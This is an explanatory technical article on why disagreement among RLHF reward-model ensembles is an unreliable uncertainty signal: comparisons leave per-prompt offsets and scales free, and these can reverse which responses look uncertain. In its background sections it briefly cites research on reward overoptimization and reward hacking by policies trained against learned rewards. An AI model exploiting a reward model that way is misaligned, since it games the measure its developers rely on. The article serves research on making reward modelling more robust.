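# Why ensemble disagreement misleads for rewards identified only up to shifts and scales

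## How reward models are learned from comparisons and why they are put in ensembles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for goals they cannot write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the *reward model*, is trained on these comparisons to score any answer. Its input is a prompt and an answer, and its output is a single number. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

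A reward model learned from limited data is wrong in places, and its scores don't show where. A common remedy is to train several reward models for the same task, called an *ensemble*, and distrust responses on which the *members* disagree. But comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two members can give the same response very different scores while agreeing on every preference.

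### Comparisons, scores and the training loss

Each item of comparison data consists of a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the response the annotator rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

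The annotator's choice contains no number, so getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p_i$ and supposes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ becomes

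$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same 73% as scores of 101 and 100.

To build the network, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small "head" that turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number. They then minimize the average of this loss over the data, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

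$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Suppose the network scores one response 1 point above another. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not. Training pushes on the score gap in proportion to the probability the network gave to the response the annotator rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most developers go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

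### Two ways of optimizing against a reward model

*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes how developers use reward models at many points after pretraining, starting with selecting training data. Two of these uses matter most for ensembles.

The simpler is *best-of-n*. The language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score:

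$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n} r(x,y_j).$$

Best-of-n leaves the language model's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of its answers. This shift is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used up to 12,500 samples per prompt and reached only 8.4, so best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to move the distribution far.

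Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The language model under training, which the literature calls the *policy* $\pi$, should earn a high reward while it stays near a starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_0$. For a fixed reward, the best policy has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, scoring 1 point above another response multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^2$, about 7.4. Training algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approach this optimum in small steps. According to Lambert, the KL penalty is still the most popular way to restrain the policy as of 2026.

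*Overoptimization* means raising the learned reward so far that the quality it stands for stops rising or starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. The gold model's score first rose like the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

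The KL penalty is a blunt way to limit this damage, because it penalizes a move towards responses equally whether the reward model scores them accurately or not. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that developers want the policy to leave its starting point wherever they can be confident of an improvement. To allow that, developers need to know which scores they can trust.

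### From one score to several

A single reward model does not indicate how uncertain its scores are. It may give a score of 2.4 to a response that resembles thousands of its training examples, and the same score to a response unlike any of them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write that models of this kind "provide no uncertainty". The predicted preference does not measure it either, since a prediction of 50% can mean that people are split or that the model has no relevant training data. The problem gets worse as reinforcement learning proceeds. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that the changing policy produces responses outside the reward model's training distribution, and that without a signal of uncertainty, the scores for those responses count as much as any others.

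The amount of comparison data affects how far optimization can usefully go. In a simplified model, Aouad and colleagues prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Past $K \approx \log M$, more divergence brings no further guaranteed gain. But this limit applies to the policy as a whole and does not identify which responses have unreliable scores.

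To build an ensemble, developers train several reward models for the same task and vary something that should not matter. The models should score a response similarly when the comparisons determine how good it is, but when they don't, the scores depend on accidents of training and differ between models. Researchers therefore interpret the spread in scores as *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from limited data and could be reduced with more.

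Eisenstein and colleagues have good evidence that comparisons leave much of the reward undetermined. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so accuracy barely distinguished them. Yet two of these models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time.

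The ways of making members differ vary greatly in cost:

- **Random seeds.** Coste and colleagues train five members on identical data with identical settings. Only the seed differs, which changes the initial weights of the head and the order of the examples.
- **Data samples.** Each member can train on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw from the comparisons with replacement.
- **Heads.** One frozen language model serves all members, and each member is a small head on top, either linear or with a few layers. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes an ensemble of this type and adds a penalty that holds each head near its own random starting weights, so that the heads stay different.
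- **Adapters and dropout.** Members can share a language model and differ in low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the network. Dropout is a related shortcut: one network scores the response several times with different units switched off at random.
- **Pretraining runs.** Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different seeds and therefore different samples of text, and fine-tuned each of them five times. This is the most expensive option and gave the most diverse members.

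None of these guarantees that the spread will reveal every mistake, because all the members can share one, such as overrating long answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the members' scores alone cannot identify such a *shared error*. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the relative error of the variance estimate is about 71%.

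### Disagreement among members and disagreement among people

Human annotators also disagree, but their disagreement is different from that of ensemble members. According to Coste and colleagues, annotators typically agree with one another on 60% to 75% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for this by treating each label as the toss of a weighted coin. As the appendix to *RewardUQ* explains, the usual assumption is that there is one fixed reward function and all the randomness in the labels comes from the coin toss. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward itself is then epistemic.

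The variance of a single label separates into the two parts. Let $Y$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be member $i$'s predicted probability of that choice. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_i(p_i) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

The first term is disagreement among members and the second is label noise, or *aleatoric* uncertainty. If every member predicts 50%, the terms are 0 and 0.25, because the members all predict that people are evenly divided. If half the members predict 90% and the other half 10%, the terms are 0.16 and 0.09. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but more comparisons would help much only in the second.

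Some methods estimate the two parts of the uncertainty separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes one variance across an ensemble of networks and another across human annotations of the same behaviour. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests for label noise by reversing some of the training preferences, and for epistemic uncertainty by using examples from outside the training distribution. Annotators may also differ because they hold different values, and an ensemble trained on their pooled labels cannot resolve those differences. Developers then have to decide whose preferences a single score should represent, as Liu and colleagues stress.

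### Rules for combining the members

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both need one number per response, so the ensemble members' scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ must be combined into one. Their mean is $\bar r$, and their *pointwise variance*, $s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$, is the variance across members of the scores for one response. Some authors divide by $k-1$ instead. Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, and response B gets 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 0.1 and −0.2.

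| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r$ | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Median | middle value of the $r_i$ | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Worst-case score | $\min_i r_i$ | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\bar r - \lambda s^2$ | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Standard-deviation penalty | $\bar r - s$ | 0.86 | 0.19 |

B ranks first under the mean and the median. A ranks first under the other three rules, because two members rate B poorly. Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as a cautious rule, because one member with a badly inflated score can pull it up. The worst-case score protects against overestimation as long as at least one member does not overestimate, but it can discard good responses. The variance penalty lies between the mean and the worst-case score, but it requires setting a coefficient $\lambda$.

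Hahami and colleagues derive three of the rules from one expression. Imagine an adversary who may replace the ensemble's distribution of scores with a less favourable one, at a price $c$ per unit of KL divergence. The reward that survives the adversary's best move is

$$-c \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/c}\Big).$$

The full expression approaches the mean when $c$ is very large and the worst-case score when $c$ is near zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it exactly equals the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2c)$. For response B and $c = 1$, it gives 0.71, close to the 0.68 in the table. The approximation is poor for large penalties. With $\lambda = 2$, the variance penalty gives B a score of −1.18, which is below the lowest member's score, while the full expression can never fall below that score.

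All five rules assume that the members' scores are comparable, so that a 2 means the same thing from every member. Training on comparisons does not ensure this. Suppose the fifth member had ended training with 3 added to both of its scores, giving 3.9 for A and 2.8 for B. Its gap would still be 1.1 and its predicted preference for A still 75%, so both versions of the member would fit any comparison of the two responses equally well. But the variance for A would rise from 0.02 to 1.34, and the variance for B would fall from 1.24 to 0.88. A, on which the members had seemed to agree, would now look more uncertain than B, and the variance penalty would select B instead of A.

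Eisenstein and colleagues warn that such constants, which can differ from prompt to prompt, make the median and the minimum meaningless. *RewardUQ* has a similar warning about standard deviations. Afrin and Shihab note that independently trained judges can also differ in scale. The spread that developers read as uncertainty can therefore come from differences between members in zero point, and sometimes in unit, that are unrelated to what the data leave unknown.

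## What comparisons determine and what they leave free

No amount of comparison data can rule out a change to a reward model's scores that leaves every predicted preference the same. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt is always such a change. Multiplying the scores by a constant usually does affect the predictions, but in practice the data often determine the scale only loosely.

### Why the offset is free

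Take any reward model $r$ and any function $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y) - r'(x,y') = r(x,y) + C(x) - r(x,y') - C(x) = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this gap, so it is the same for $r$ and $r'$. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of these probabilities over all comparisons, so $r$ and $r'$ fit any dataset equally well, however large. $C$ can be very irregular; for example, it could add 40 to every score for prompts about cooking and subtract 3 everywhere else.

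The converse also holds. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ predict the same probability for every pair of responses to $x$. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so their reward gaps are equal too. Fix one response $y_0$. Then $r'(x,y) - r(x,y) = r'(x,y_0) - r(x,y_0)$ for every $y$. The right-hand side does not depend on $y$, so the two models differ only by a constant for that prompt. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) uses this fact in a proof about preference training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt.

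For a single reward model this freedom is harmless. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective. Adding $C(x)$ multiplies $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ by the same factor for every response, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Best-of-n also picks the same response. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that ambiguity in a reward function matters only for uses whose result differs between reward functions that fit the data equally well. Computing an ensemble's pointwise variance is such a use, because each member has its own $C(x)$.

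### Counting the free constants

The proof shows that at least one constant is free for each prompt. The total number of free constants equals the number of connected components in a graph that has a point for each prompt-response pair and a line between any two points that an annotator compared. If we add a separate constant to each point's score, the probability of a comparison stays the same only if both of its responses receive the same constant. All points connected by a chain of lines must therefore share one constant, while points with no such chain between them can have different ones.

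Suppose a prompt has four responses, and annotators compared the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The graph for this prompt has two components, so without further assumptions the data do not determine whether the first response is better than the third. One comparison between the second and the third would join the components and leave a single free constant.

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives the example of two studies in which people compare drinks. Researchers can combine the studies only if at least one drink appears in both. Even within one study, two people can state identical preferences although one likes all the drinks and the other dislikes them all.

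Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Public chatbot rankings have estimated scores for 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. With so many comparisons among so few models, the comparison graph is connected, which leaves one additive constant free in the scores. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in just one comparison, so the graph consists of isolated pairs, and a dataset of 20,000 such comparisons has 20,000 components.

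A neural network has less freedom than this count suggests, because the same weights produce all its scores, so training on one pair also affects the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a network's score gaps approach the true gaps as comparisons accumulate. But their guarantee covers only the kinds of gaps that the comparisons sample. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the network's scores can still shift by any function of the prompt that it can compute, without changing the loss.

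### Comparisons across prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. An annotator could judge whether one response answers a tax question better than another fulfills a request for a poem. Such a comparison links the two prompts in the graph. If the responses to each of 1,000 prompts already form one component, 999 comparisons across prompts, chosen to connect all the components, would reduce the free constants from 1,000 to one, though a single noisy label gives only a rough estimate of the difference in reward between two responses.

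Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason, which is label quality. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, as two samples from the same model for the same prompt often are. Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average quality across prompts is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The expected gap between two random responses is then 1.13 within a prompt and 1.60 across prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, these wider gaps produce more correct labels on average.

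They also tested the idea on six language models and two conversation datasets, using 40,000 comparisons labelled by an existing reward model. The reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons chose better responses in best-of-500 sampling. The advantage was large when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, but shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

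This is good evidence about label quality but only weak evidence about offsets. Best-of-500 ranks responses to one prompt, so it does not test whether scores are comparable between prompts. The simulated annotator had a score for every response and could compare any two, whereas people may have no common standard for comparing a poem with tax advice. And if the annotating model was trained on comparisons within prompts, its offsets were partly arbitrary, and the cross-prompt labels would have passed them on to the new models.

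### How training sets the offset anyway

A trained network still outputs a definite number, so something must determine its level. The last layer usually computes $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the text, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a single number called the bias. For any parameter $\theta$ of the network, the gradient of the loss on one comparison is

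$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y^+) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y^-)\big].$$

Raising $b$ by 1 raises both scores by 1. The bracket is then $1 - 1 = 0$, so the gradient on the bias is zero for every comparison.

For the weights $w$, the bracket equals $h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)$, so any feature with the same value in both responses cancels. For example, if a feature for cooking prompts has the value 4 for both responses, a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to both scores, and the comparison doesn't change that weight. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) reports that, as a side effect of this cancellation, pairs with similar representations receive weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly. A modified loss that corrects for the distance between representations raised accuracy by more than 5% on average on reasoning comparisons, where that distance tends to be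 small.

The offset therefore comes partly from initialization. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an early experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, draws the initial weights at random with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of features. If the features have a typical size of 1, a new model's initial scores have a standard deviation of about 1, and responses with similar representations start with nearly the same random score.

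Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at each step, but at typical settings it is far too weak to remove such leftovers. The reproduction trains for about 1,450 steps (92,858 comparisons in batches of 64) with a learning rate of at most 0.000003. Even with a decay coefficient of 0.01, a common default, a weight that received no other updates would shrink by less than 0.005% over the whole run.

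Generalization also contributes to the offset. Suppose one ensemble member learns from some prompts that citing a source is worth 1.5 points. On another prompt, where every response cites a source, it adds 1.5 to every score. A second member that learned a value of 0.5 will score these responses 1 point lower, even if the two members agree on every gap between the responses. This offset reflects something the members learned, but comparisons within the second prompt cannot determine which value is better.

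The reproduction used four random seeds to train reward models at each of three sizes. In the table, the numbers after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

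The seeds are almost equally accurate, yet their average scores differ by whole points. For the middle size, the average varies more between seeds than scores vary within a typical model. Each average is taken over many prompts, so it reflects the overall level but not how the offset changes from prompt to prompt. The last column is much more stable, which suggests that changing only the seed affects the scale far less than the level.

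Because training does not change the bias, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* sets it by hand at the end so that human-written reference summaries score 0 on average. Even if the means in the table were computed after this adjustment, they show that models trained with different seeds can differ in average reward on other texts.

### When the data fix the scale

Doubling all the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but, unlike adding a constant to them, changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators prefer one response to another. A score gap of 1 gives a predicted probability of 73% and an average loss of 0.58. Doubling the gap raises the probability to 88% and the loss to 0.67, while halving it lowers the probability to 62% and raises the loss to 0.61. The best gap is the logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. With enough repeated labels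 and a correct logistic model, the data determine the sign and size of every gap within a component.

The information about the size of reward differences comes from the annotators' inconsistency. If they always chose the better response, their choices would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for sequences of actions, showing that noiseless comparisons leave at least a positive scale factor free, while comparisons with logistic noise do not. They caution that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, in which every pair recurs many times.

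The noise in annotators' judgments also sets the unit of the scores. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator judges quality with a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. A standard logistic distribution has a scale of 1, and score gaps are measured in multiples of that scale. If the scale were $b$ instead, the preference probability for a quality gap $\Delta$ would be $\sigma(\Delta/b)$, and the model would learn $\Delta/b$. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Louis Thurstone's older model, whose scores have a different unit.

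### Labels that never conflict

The log-odds argument holds only if some annotators disagree. If a response wins its only comparison, the loss is 0.007 at a reward gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best.

In 1957 Ford gave the exact condition under which best-fitting scores exist. However one splits the items into two non-empty groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, it must be possible to follow arrows from any item to any other. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique best-fitting set of scores, once a constraint such as "the scores sum to zero" has removed the free constant.

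Suppose that among three responses, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. The condition holds, and the best-fitting scores are all equal. Without C's win over A, the condition fails and the best-fitting gaps are infinite. In general, the condition fails if the responses can be split into two groups that were never compared with each other, which leaves the offset between the groups free, or into two groups where one won every comparison with the other, which makes the best-fitting gap between them infinite.

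Typical reward-model data violate Ford's condition everywhere, because a response that appears in a single comparison has either only won or only lost. Shared weights help, since similar pairs with opposite labels pull the same weights in opposite directions, but they don't always help enough. If some $w$ ranks all the training pairs correctly for fixed features, then $2w$ does too, with a lower loss. A large network that memorizes its training labels can reach this situation, and its scale then depends on when training stops and on the learning rate and regularization. Ensemble members that share these settings will often end up with similar scales because of the settings, not the data.

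Even when the best-fitting gap is finite, the data determine large gaps poorly. Raising the preference probability from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% changes the gap by 0.70. For this reason, Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in quality, which works against their argument for using cross-prompt comparisons to get wider gaps.

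Reading gaps as log-odds is also riskier on unfamiliar data. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that larger gaps went with higher accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the predicted probabilities did not match the observed frequencies well. This is probably because the held-out comparisons covered 241 pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, while the training data covered only 47.

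### Annotators with different amounts of noise

Suppose an annotator prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the quality gap and $\beta$ is the annotator's reliability, not the KL coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the labels are random, and at very large $\beta$ they are almost always correct. The data determine only the product $\beta\Delta$, so doubling every quality gap and halving the reliability leaves the probabilities unchanged. The simulations by Sun and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 0.5, where 38% of labels were wrong, to 10, where 5% were. Two reward models trained on labels from opposite ends of that range could agree perfectly about quality and still differ in scale by a factor of 20.

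Pooling labels from annotators with different reliabilities distorts the learned reward gaps, so no single scale relates them to the true quality gaps. Suppose half the annotators have a reliability of 0.5 and half have a reliability of 3. For a quality gap of 1, the pooled preference is 79%, so the model learns a gap of 1.31. For a quality gap of 2, the pooled preference is 86% and the learned gap is 1.85. Doubling the true gap therefore increases the learned gap by only 41%. Ensemble members trained on the same pooled labels will all learn roughly this distortion, so their disagreement will not reveal it, although members trained on labels from different annotators will disagree because of it.

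Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that when annotators' tastes differ, a Bradley-Terry model can represent the split vote only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' rewards. If 60% of annotators strongly prefer one response and 40% strongly prefer the other, the model learns a gap of 0.41. It would learn the same gap if every annotator slightly preferred the first response but mistakenly chose the second 40% of the time.

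### Models that also learn a variance

Some reward models output a variance as well as a score, to represent split votes directly. In the Gaussian version, the quality of a response is a normal random variable with mean $r(x,y)$ and standard deviation $s(x,y)$. The probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

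where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Proposition 1 of Fang and colleagues states that two changes leave this probability the same. One can add any constant $b$ to $r$, which cancels in the numerator. One can also multiply both $r$ and $s$ by any positive number $c$, which then cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

If two rewards differ by 1 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted preference for the higher one is 76%. A gap of 10 with standard deviations of 10 also gives 76%, although the variances are 100 times as large. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the spread of the noise, so its rewards can't be rescaled in this way without changing the predicted preferences. When a model learns the spread too, comparisons don't fix the unit of reward, so its variances can't be compared with those of another model trained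 in the same way.

Fang and colleagues state the result with one $b$ and one $c$ for the whole model. If all comparisons stay within prompts, the same algebra applies to each prompt separately, so $b$ and $c$ can vary from prompt to prompt. Then even the same model's variances for two prompts are not comparable, unless the network's shared weights happen to keep $b$ and $c$ consistent across prompts. The remedy Fang and colleagues propose, two threshold labels for individual responses, is a normalization method.

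### Tasks with several steps

Comparisons leave even more free when a reward function assigns a number to each step of a task and annotators compare whole sequences. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the state $s$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$ is called potential shaping. In the discounted total for an entire sequence, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If $\Phi$ has the same value at every possible starting state, all totals shift by the same amount and comparisons cannot reveal the change, though the rewards for individual steps may look very different.

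Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom disappears if annotators also compare fragments of any length, again with logistic noise and unlimited data. Those fragments include the empty one, whose total reward is zero by definition, so comparing a single step with the empty fragment fixes the zero point.

### Labels on single responses

For language models, labels on single responses can also determine the reward's shift. Annotators may mark a response as toxic or harmless, or as factually correct or not, without comparing it with another. The usual model for such *pointwise* labels is $P(\text{positive} \mid x,y) = \sigma(r(x,y))$, with no second score to subtract. Adding 2 to a score of 0 raises the predicted probability from 50% to 88%, so a shift changes how well the model fits the labels. The gradient on the bias is the predicted probability minus the label, so training moves the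 bias until the average prediction matches the average label. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore combine reward models trained on pointwise labels without any adjustment. For one of their summarization tasks, they used models that predict whether a source text supports a statement.

Treating comparisons as pointwise labels also fixes the level, but gives it a different meaning. Sun and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without showing it the opponent, and use the log-odds of winning as the score. These classifiers generally outperformed Bradley-Terry models in best-of-500 sampling, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Each comparison within a prompt has one winner and one loser, so the average chance of winning is 50% whether the responses to that prompt are all excellent or all poor. A score of zero therefore means an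 even chance of winning against the other responses to the prompt, rather than an even chance of having the property itself, as it does for a toxicity or factuality model.

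## How free offsets distort disagreement

Part of an ensemble's pointwise variance comes from the members' free offsets. The amount the offsets add can differ between responses, because they combine with the members' disagreements about each one. This can reverse the order of the responses from least to most uncertain, so developers can't trust that order as they could if the offsets added the same amount for every response.

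### Three terms in the pointwise variance

Take one prompt and a fixed set of responses to it. Let $b_i$ be member $i$'s average score over the set, and let $c_i(y) = r_i(y) - b_i$ be its centred score for response $y$. Adding a constant to all of the member's scores changes $b_i$ by that constant and leaves $c_i(y)$ as it was, so $b_i$ absorbs the whole of the free offset. Since $r_i(y) = c_i(y) + b_i$, the variance across members is

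$$\mathrm{Var}_i\big(r_i(y)\big) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(c_i(y)\big) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_i\big(c_i(y), b_i\big) + \mathrm{Var}_i(b_i).$$

The variance of the centred scores measures how much the ensemble members disagree about $y$ relative to the other responses. The variance of the offsets is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when developers compare two of those responses, but it can make one prompt look more uncertain than another.

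The covariance does not cancel. It is positive if the members with high offsets also score $y$ high relative to the other responses, and negative if they score it relatively low. Two responses have the same covariance term if all members agree on the gap between their scores. Otherwise the terms can differ, and can raise one response's variance while lowering another's.

### A three-member example

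Suppose members A, B and C score three responses. We then subtract 2 from all of A's scores, add 2 to all of B's, and leave C's unchanged. The variances in the table are calculated with a divisor of 3.

| Response | Scores from A, B, C | Variance | Scores after the shifts | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1, 3, 1 | 2.67 |
| $y_2$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −2, 2, 0 | 2.67 |
| $y_3$ | 3, −1, 1 | 2.67 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

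Every member's predictions stay the same. A still puts $y_3$ 2 points above $y_1$ and predicts that 88% of people prefer $y_3$. B still puts it 2 points below, and C still scores the two equally. But the variances have swapped, so the response that looked uncertain now looks certain and the other two look uncertain.

The ensemble means are 1, 0 and 1 before and after the shifts, so $y_1$ and $y_3$ tie. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance penalty originally scores the three responses 1, 0 and −0.33 and selects $y_1$. After the shifts, it scores them −0.33, −1.33 and 1 and selects $y_3$. The worst-case scores change from 1, 0 and −1 to −1, −2 and 1, so the worst-case rule also switches from $y_1$ to $y_3$.

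The comparisons support the original and shifted scores equally. In both sets, the members agree that $y_1$ is 1 point better than $y_2$, and they disagree about how $y_3$ compares with those two. The disagreement appears at $y_3$ in the original scores because every member happens to give $y_2$ the same value. Shifting the scores so that every member gives $y_3$ the same value moves the disagreement to $y_1$ and $y_2$.

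Centring each member's scores over the three responses gives the terms of the formula, rounded here to two decimals:

| Term | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of centred scores, before and after | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| 2 × covariance, before | −0.59 | −0.59 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Variance of offsets, before | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 × covariance, after | 1.19 | 1.19 | −2.37 | 0 |
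| Variance of offsets, after | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The shifts do not change the centred variances, and the variance of the offsets adds the same 0.89 to every response's variance. The reversal therefore comes entirely from the covariance.

### How large the covariance term can get

The magnitude of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Suppose that, across members, the centred scores for a response have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 2. The centred variance is then 0.25, while the covariance term, which is twice the covariance, can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. A larger spread of offsets therefore raises all the variances and also makes the ranking of responses by disagreement within a prompt less reliable.

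The covariance term rarely reaches these limits. But even if offsets are unrelated to centred scores, the two will be correlated by chance in a small ensemble. For $k$ members with normally distributed offsets, this chance correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k-1}$. With five members that is 0.5, which makes the covariance term about 1, positive or negative, or four times the variance developers want to measure. With 50 members the covariance term is still about 0.29.

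The correlation may also be systematic. Suppose the members differ only in how many points they give for each source a response cites, and that this number has a variance of 1 across members. If three responses cite one, two and three sources, their pointwise variances are 1, 4 and 9. The centred variances are 1, 0 and 1, so relative to the average response, the members disagree as much about the first as about the third. The pointwise variance is higher for the third because a member that gives more points per source has a higher offset on this prompt and also scores the third response higher relative to the average. A variance penalty would push the policy towards citing fewer sources. Adding more members would not help, since the correlation is not due to chance.

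### Why the mean is safe within a prompt

The ensemble mean of a response is $\bar r(y) = \bar c(y) + \bar b$, where $\bar c(y)$ is the average centred score and $\bar b$ is the average offset. Since $\bar b$ is the same for every response to the prompt, it is harmless in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, just like a single reward model's offset.

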